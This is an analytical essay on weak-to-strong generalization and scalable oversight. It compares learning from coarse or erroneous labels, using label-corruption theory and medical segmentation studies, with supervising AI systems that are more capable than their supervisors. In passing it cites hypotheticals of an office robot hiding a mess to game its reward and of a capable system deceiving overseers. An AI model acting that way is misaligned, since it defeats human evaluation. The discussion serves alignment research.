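Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study this problem for language models. They assume that a model's answers come from a mixture of hidden concepts, which can be thought of as ways of responding. Pretraining gives the model the wrong mixture for the new task, and the weak labels also contain errors. In this setting, training on the weak labels does not converge to the true function, however much data there is.

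This is because ordinary training in effect averages two biased sources, the pretrained model and the weak labels. If the correct answer is 10, and the model tends toward 12 and the labels toward 14, any weighted average lies between 12 and 14. Biases in opposite directions could cancel, but only with the right weights.

In label refinement, a common alternative, the pretrained model takes several weakly labeled examples as input and generates new labels, which become the training data. This can remove errors in the weak labels because the model only has to infer which concept they indicate. But the model may still give some weight to the wrong concept, and Somerstep and colleagues show that refinement does not converge to the true function either.

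These results are compatible with those of Lang and colleagues and Charikar and colleagues, who make different assumptions and prove only that a student can improve on its labeler. Convergence to the true function is still possible, since Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that achieves it by combining the pretrained model's data with the weak labels and statistically separating the hidden concepts. The procedure requires knowing the mathematical form of each concept's answers, and they present it as an ideal for comparison rather than a practical training method.

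## Does success with coarse labels carry over to a less competent labeler?

Models trained on boxes or scribbles often come close to full supervision on ordinary photographs. Someone whose labelers cannot judge the answer might take this as encouragement, but there is an argument against doing so:

1. A correct coarse label never rules out the true mask, so training never penalizes a model for predicting it.
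2. Many wrong masks fit the same label. Other knowledge has to select the true mask from among them, such as the assumption that objects end at visible edges, or whatever the model learned in pretraining.
3. A labeler with a systematic error rules out the true mask on the affected kind of image. Training then penalizes the correct prediction, and more images of that kind repeat the penalty.
4. Success with coarse labels therefore shows that other knowledge can choose between masks when the labels don't favor a wrong one. It doesn't show that this knowledge can prevail when they do.

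Success with coarse labels is not evidence that learning from a less competent labeler is a solvable problem. It may still be solvable, and students do sometimes correct their labelers' errors, for instance when they cannot tell the mislabeled cases from correctly labeled ones.

The evidence that pretrained knowledge can fill in what a label leaves out, as SAM did for boxes, does carry over. A student needs to start with such knowledge if it is going to see past its labeler's mistakes, and the segmentation results make it plausible that a model could have it, at least for familiar objects. The results don't show whether that knowledge would survive training on labels that contradict it. There are four replies to this objection.

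### Undoing a known corruption

One argument that the success carries over is that coarse labels and wrong labels are both distorted versions of a true label, and that a trainer can undo the distortion mathematically. The best source for this argument is van Rooyen and Williamson's *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (2018), which treats both kinds of label in one framework. In one of its examples, a learner wants to predict diagnoses as well as an expert but has data only from a less competent labeler, the expert's apprentice.

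They describe the labeler with a corruption matrix. Each column is a true class, and its entries are the chances of each label. Suppose an apprentice misses 40% of tumor pixels and marks 10% of healthy pixels as tumor:

```
                   truly tumor    truly healthy
labeled tumor          0.6             0.1
labeled healthy        0.4             0.9
```

Now take a group of pixels that look alike, 30% of which are tumor. The apprentice marks 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25% of them. Anyone who knows the matrix can work backward:

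```
true share = (marked share − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = (0.25 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.3
```

The training loss allows the same correction. If L(tumor) and L(healthy) are the ordinary losses for the two classes, the corrected losses are

```
pixel labeled tumor:      1.8 · L(tumor)   − 0.8 · L(healthy)
pixel labeled healthy:    1.2 · L(healthy) − 0.2 · L(tumor)
```

For a pixel that is truly tumor, the apprentice gives the first label 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average is exactly L(tumor). Training on the apprentice's labels then has the same target as training on the expert's, but it needs more data to reach the same accuracy. In this example, van Rooyen and Williamson's bounds suggest between 2 and 3.2 times as many labels.

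The framework also covers coarse labels, represented as sets of candidate classes that always include the true class and include each wrong class with a fixed probability. A correction exists for these sets in all but a few unusual cases.

However, the method requires a corruption that is fixed, known and invertible. Tags and blind spots both fail to meet this, for different reasons.

A tag lists the classes that appear in the mask, so its corruption is known by definition. For the nine-pixel image, the matrix has 512 columns, one for each mask, and two rows. The row "object present" has a 1 in 511 columns, and the row "no object" has a 1 in the other. We can write this matrix without studying the labeler. But no calculation can recover the mask from the tag "object present", because 511 masks lead to it. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) explain in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*,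 an earlier version of the 2018 paper, that a corruption that cannot be inverted may give the same data for two different truths. The 2018 paper leaves out multiple-instance learning, which includes learning from tags, because it isn't invertible. Models trained on tags instead use assumptions about objects to get from the tag to the mask.

With a less competent labeler, the trainer doesn't know the matrix, and it changes with the content of the image. The 2018 paper leaves this case out as well. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the formula for error rates that vary from one kind of example to another:

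```
true share = (marked share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)
```

If the labeler always misses one type of lesion and never marks anything falsely, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about that type. If the labeler misses the type only some of the time, the formula works, but the trainer needs the correct rates of misses and false marks. Suppose 25% of a region is marked. The region is 30% tumor if the labeler misses 40% of tumor and falsely marks 10% of healthy tissue, but 83% tumor if the labeler misses 70% of tumor and never marks anything falsely. A trainer who assumed the first pair of rates would mark the region as healthy, while one who assumed the second would use the same labels to mark it as tumor.

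According to *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, a trainer can sometimes estimate the apprentice's error rates from the flawed labels alone. If some pixels are certainly tumor and others certainly healthy, a model trained on the apprentice's labels learns tumor probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6. The lowest is the apprentice's false-alarm rate, and the highest is one minus the miss rate. The trainer doesn't need these rates to compare models by balanced error, which is the average of a model's miss rate and false-alarm rate, because balanced error ranks models in the same order on flawed labels as on correct ones.

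This works well for a labeler who is equally unreliable on all tumors, but it fails for one who consistently misses one kind. Suppose the labeler always marks ordinary tumors, never marks faint ones, and makes no other mistakes. The learned probabilities then run from 0 to 1, as they would with a perfect labeler, so the estimate leads to no correction.

When the matrix is uncertain, van Rooyen and Williamson also suggest training a model for each of several candidate matrices and keeping the one that does best on a small set of correct labels. That works if someone can supply those labels. They warn that assuming the wrong matrix can make a worse model look better than a good one.

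### Pointing a model to what it already knows

Burns and colleagues offer a different reason for optimism. They argue that the labeler only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows," rather than teach it anything new. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Rough labels might then be enough to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the trainer wants.

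Coarse but correct labels can bring out a pretrained segmentation model's latent knowledge. SAM3 mostly needed tags to correct its class names, and a few correct pixels per image greatly improved MedSAM's outlines of the optic cup. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that flawed feedback can also bring out such knowledge in a pretrained language model.

The dispute is over which concept flawed labels indicate. A capable model may be able to represent both "tumor" and "tissue that a radiologist would outline". Radiologists' labels fit the second concept better, because it also accounts for the tumors they miss. The tags for SAM3 and the points for MedSAM were correct, so they didn't have this problem.

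A 2025 forum post titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the student to someone who learns from a textbook full of typos. A reader who can only think in grammatical sentences can't reproduce the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But a strong enough student can also learn the labeler's errors, so the post predicts that the method will fail once the gap between student and labeler is large enough. It also predicts a ceiling at about the best performance found in the pretraining data.

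The post analyzes the problem in terms of odds. Suppose a student starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the truth over the labeler's version, and every mislabeled example doubles the odds of the labeler's version. After seven examples, the odds are 128 to 99 in the labeler's favor. The post proposes giving each further label less weight, so that the total influence of the labels has a limit. If all the labels together could change the odds by a factor of 10 at most, the truth would stay ahead by 99 to 10. The same limit would also keep good labels from correcting a student that started with equally strong odds in favor of something false.

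For some tasks, the pretrained model may also have no relevant knowledge for the labels to elicit. A model pretrained on photographs, or on scans labeled by radiologists, has had little chance to learn what a barely visible tumor looks like. SPCNet found some tumors that radiologists had missed, but it had trained on masks derived from removed tissue.

Other versions of the reply rely on more carefully chosen labels. Burns and colleagues describe a variant in which the labeler provides reliable labels for easy examples and none for hard ones. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests training a model on questions that people can answer, so that it learns the concept "truth" and applies it to questions they can't answer. Ansh, in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, would rather train models in difficult fields where people can check the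 work, such as cryptography, and hope that the good behavior extends to fields where people can't check it.

I find these versions more promising because they avoid wrong labels instead of trying to overcome them. If the labels that remain are correct, training never penalizes a correct answer, as with scribbles. But these versions share a weakness with scribbles and tags, which is that the training data fits more than one interpretation. Just as "train" and "train and rails" fit the same tags, "true" and "what a careful person would believe" give the same answers on every question that people can answer correctly. The two differ on the questions that people can't answer correctly, which are the ones that matter. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* concedes that using such a method on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization." A commenter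 in *openai superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a LessWrong discussion, likewise doubts that anyone would know whether it had worked. Developers of segmentation models don't face this difficulty, because they can compare the results with correct masks.

### Distant supervision

A third reply appeals to precedent. Researchers who work on AI safety have themselves proposed weak supervision as a way to oversee AI systems. Dario Amodei and colleagues did so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they list "distant supervision" as one approach to scalable oversight. Instead of evaluating individual decisions, people would give the system information about its decisions in the aggregate, or noisy hints about the correct evaluations. The paper mentions three existing methods:

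- People state an average, for example that each sentence contains at least one noun on average.
- People write rules that each generate many weak labels.
- A system starts from a few labeling rules that cover only some cases and extrapolates more general patterns.

The paper claims only that extending this work to agents "could provide an approach" that complements its main proposal. It notes that agents would be harder because feedback is interactive and the examples are not independent.

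More importantly, the paper assumes a competent labeler. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the trainer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. There isn't time for that after every training run, so the robot learns mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. The main proposal combines many of these signals with a few thorough evaluations. A robot that hides a mess under the rug gains nothing in the long run, because a thorough inspection would find the mess. The problem here is that thorough labels take too long to collect, and coarse labels are a sensible solution to it.

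The term "scalable oversight" has since come to also cover supervising models more capable than their supervisors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that people could not tell whether a sufficiently intelligent system was acting in their interest or deceiving them, so overseeing it is no longer a matter of data efficiency or human effort. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives two separate reasons for scalable oversight: frequent evaluation is expensive, and some behavior is too complex to evaluate easily. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the term only in relation to models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Someone who reads the 2016 proposal with this later definition in mind will credit distant supervision with more than its proposers claimed. Success with coarse labels supports using distant supervision to address the expense of frequent evaluation,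 but is little evidence that it helps with behavior too complex to evaluate easily.

Aggregate information could still help correct a less competent labeler's errors if it comes from a better source. In the nine-pixel example, someone might know that the object covers five pixels without knowing which five. That rules out the labeler's three-pixel row but leaves 126 possible masks, including the plus. A hospital could use its records of removed prostates in the same way. If the tumors in those prostates are much larger on average than the ones its radiologists outline, the outlines must be missing some tumor tissue, although the average doesn't show where.

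*What Is AI Safety?* also describes sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods. Non-experts supervise a model on a task where experts exist, and the experts then judge the result. Researchers hope that methods that work there will also work where no expert exists. Bhattacharya and colleagues' comparison of radiologists and pathologists comes close to such a test, because the pathologist could check what models had learned from the radiologists. Few of the coarse-label experiments qualify, since the people who drew the boxes and scribbles could usually have judged the final masks themselves.

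### Asking only what the labeler can judge

The last reply turns coarseness into a remedy. If false labels appear when people have to give more detail than they know, a trainer could ask for less. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, took this a long way. They trained object detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with tags, without asking anyone to draw a box:

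1. A detector trained on the tags proposes one box for each class in an image.
2. An annotator answers "yes" if the box has an intersection over union of at least 50% with the correct one, and "no" otherwise.
3. The next detector trains only on the boxes that received a "yes".
4. After a "no", the method discards every candidate box that overlaps the rejected one by at least 50%, and the new detector chooses from those left.

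Each answer took 1.6 seconds on average. In a second version, annotators also said what was wrong with a rejected box, such as when it contained only part of the object, which took 2.4 seconds. The table gives mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, on test images.

| Information beyond tags | Annotation time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% |
| Yes or no | 5.8 hours | 45% |
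| Yes, or the type of error | 7.7 hours | 45% |
| Drawn boxes | 33–53 hours | 51% |

With only 5.8 hours for drawing boxes, the score would have been 30–33%. The annotators were wrong in 14.8% of their "yes" answers and 8.5% of their "no" answers. Most of these mistakes were on boxes close to the 50% limit, and detectors trained with simulated, error-free answers performed about as well as those trained with the annotators' answers.

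These annotators could have drawn the boxes, so the experiment shows that coarse questions save time. The reply also assumes that people can recognize an answer they could not have produced, which is sometimes true. In Chatterjee and colleagues' study, 13 of the prostate cancers that radiologists had missed became recognizable once the readers knew where to look. Showing radiologists candidate outlines and asking for a "yes" or "no" might recover some of those 13, but it would not recover the 19 that stayed invisible.

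For those 19, a radiologist would presumably answer "no" to a correct outline, so a coarse label can be as wrong as a full mask when the labeler cannot see the object. A wrong "no" does lasting damage in this method because it removes the correct box and everything similar from the search. Even among the photographs, 48% of the annotators' mistakes involved objects that covered less than a tenth of the image.

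Another option is to get the coarse label from a more competent source. A biopsy can show that a prostate contains cancer even when nobody can see it on the scan. The result applies to the whole scan, like a tag. A positive result rules out only the empty mask, but a negative result is as specific as a full outline because the empty mask is the only one left.

The training data in *Anatomically guided self-adapting deep neural network for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (Karagoz, Alis and colleagues, 2023) reflect this asymmetry. Of 1,500 MRI scans, the 425 with significant cancer had outlines, and the other 1,075 had only a result for the whole scan. On scans from other hospitals, the model had an AUC of 0.886 for telling which patients had significant cancer. Karagoz and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Mehta and colleagues, that learned from whole-scan results alone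 and had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.77 on outside data. The outlines probably don't explain all of the difference, because a later version of Mehta and colleagues' model used outlines and reached only 0.70 on outside data.

Coarsening therefore has two conditions. The coarse answer must be true, and it must leave few enough masks for other knowledge to choose between. The labeler's mask in the nine-pixel example shows how these conditions pull against each other:

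| What the trainer keeps of the labeler's mask | Compatible masks | True plus among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | no |
| The three marked pixels, with the rest unknown | 64 | yes |
| "Object present" | 511 | yes |

Keeping only the three marked pixels is the best compromise here, but that label is correct only because this labeler omits parts of the object and never marks background. If the labeler had outlined healthy tissue next to a tumor, only the last row would be safe. To choose between the two rows, the trainer has to know what kind of mistake the labeler makes. The three pixels are also consistent with every pixel being object, so the trainer would need other images with confirmed background, such as scans with a negative biopsy.

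Ansh suggests having labelers label only the examples they feel very confident about. This helps if they feel less confident when they are less accurate, as they probably do with a blurry photograph. But when a tumor is invisible on a scan, a radiologist sees what looks like normal tissue and has no particular reason to feel unsure.

### Questions for a new result

A reader can ask a few questions to judge whether a new result with weak labels suggests that labels from a less competent labeler would also work. The table applies these questions to the claim by Karagoz and colleagues that their method "provides high performance" in detecting significant prostate cancer.

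| Question | Karagoz and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Could the labelers have given the correct mask with enough time? | For most cancers, probably. In the outside test data, a radiologist drew the outlines with the pathology results at hand. |
| Do the labels ever rule out the true mask? | They do if a scan counted as negative contains a significant cancer. |
| Would such errors recur on the same image content? | Possibly. In the test data, a man with a normal-looking scan could count as negative without a biopsy, after two years with no sign of cancer. |
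| Where else did correct labels enter? | A second model, trained on masks of the prostate's zones, supplied additional input. |
| Could the test reveal the labelers' mistakes? | Partly. Of the 288 positive test scans, 275 came with pathology from the removed prostate. |
| Did the student outperform its labelers on the same cases? | The study compares the model with other models and with a retrained version of itself, not with radiologists. |

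The claim is about sorting patients, and it holds up reasonably well there. The evidence that the outlines are accurate is weaker. Average precision, which depends on finding the individual cancers, was 0.50 on the outside data, and a prediction had to overlap the reference outline by only 10% to count as correct. The result provides little evidence about less competent labelers, because the people who drew the test outlines had information that the scan alone doesn't provide, and Karagoz and colleagues describe the training labels as similar.

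*Deep learning–assisted prostate cancer detection on bi-parametric MRI* (Hosseinzadeh, Saha and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the case in question. Its model learned from suspicion scores that radiologists had assigned to 1,952 men's scans during routine reporting, and was tested on 296 men from another center with biopsy results. Karagoz and colleagues give its AUC on that test as 0.85. To find out whether the model had learned more than its labelers knew, one would have to score the radiologists on the same 296 men and look separately at the cancers they missed.
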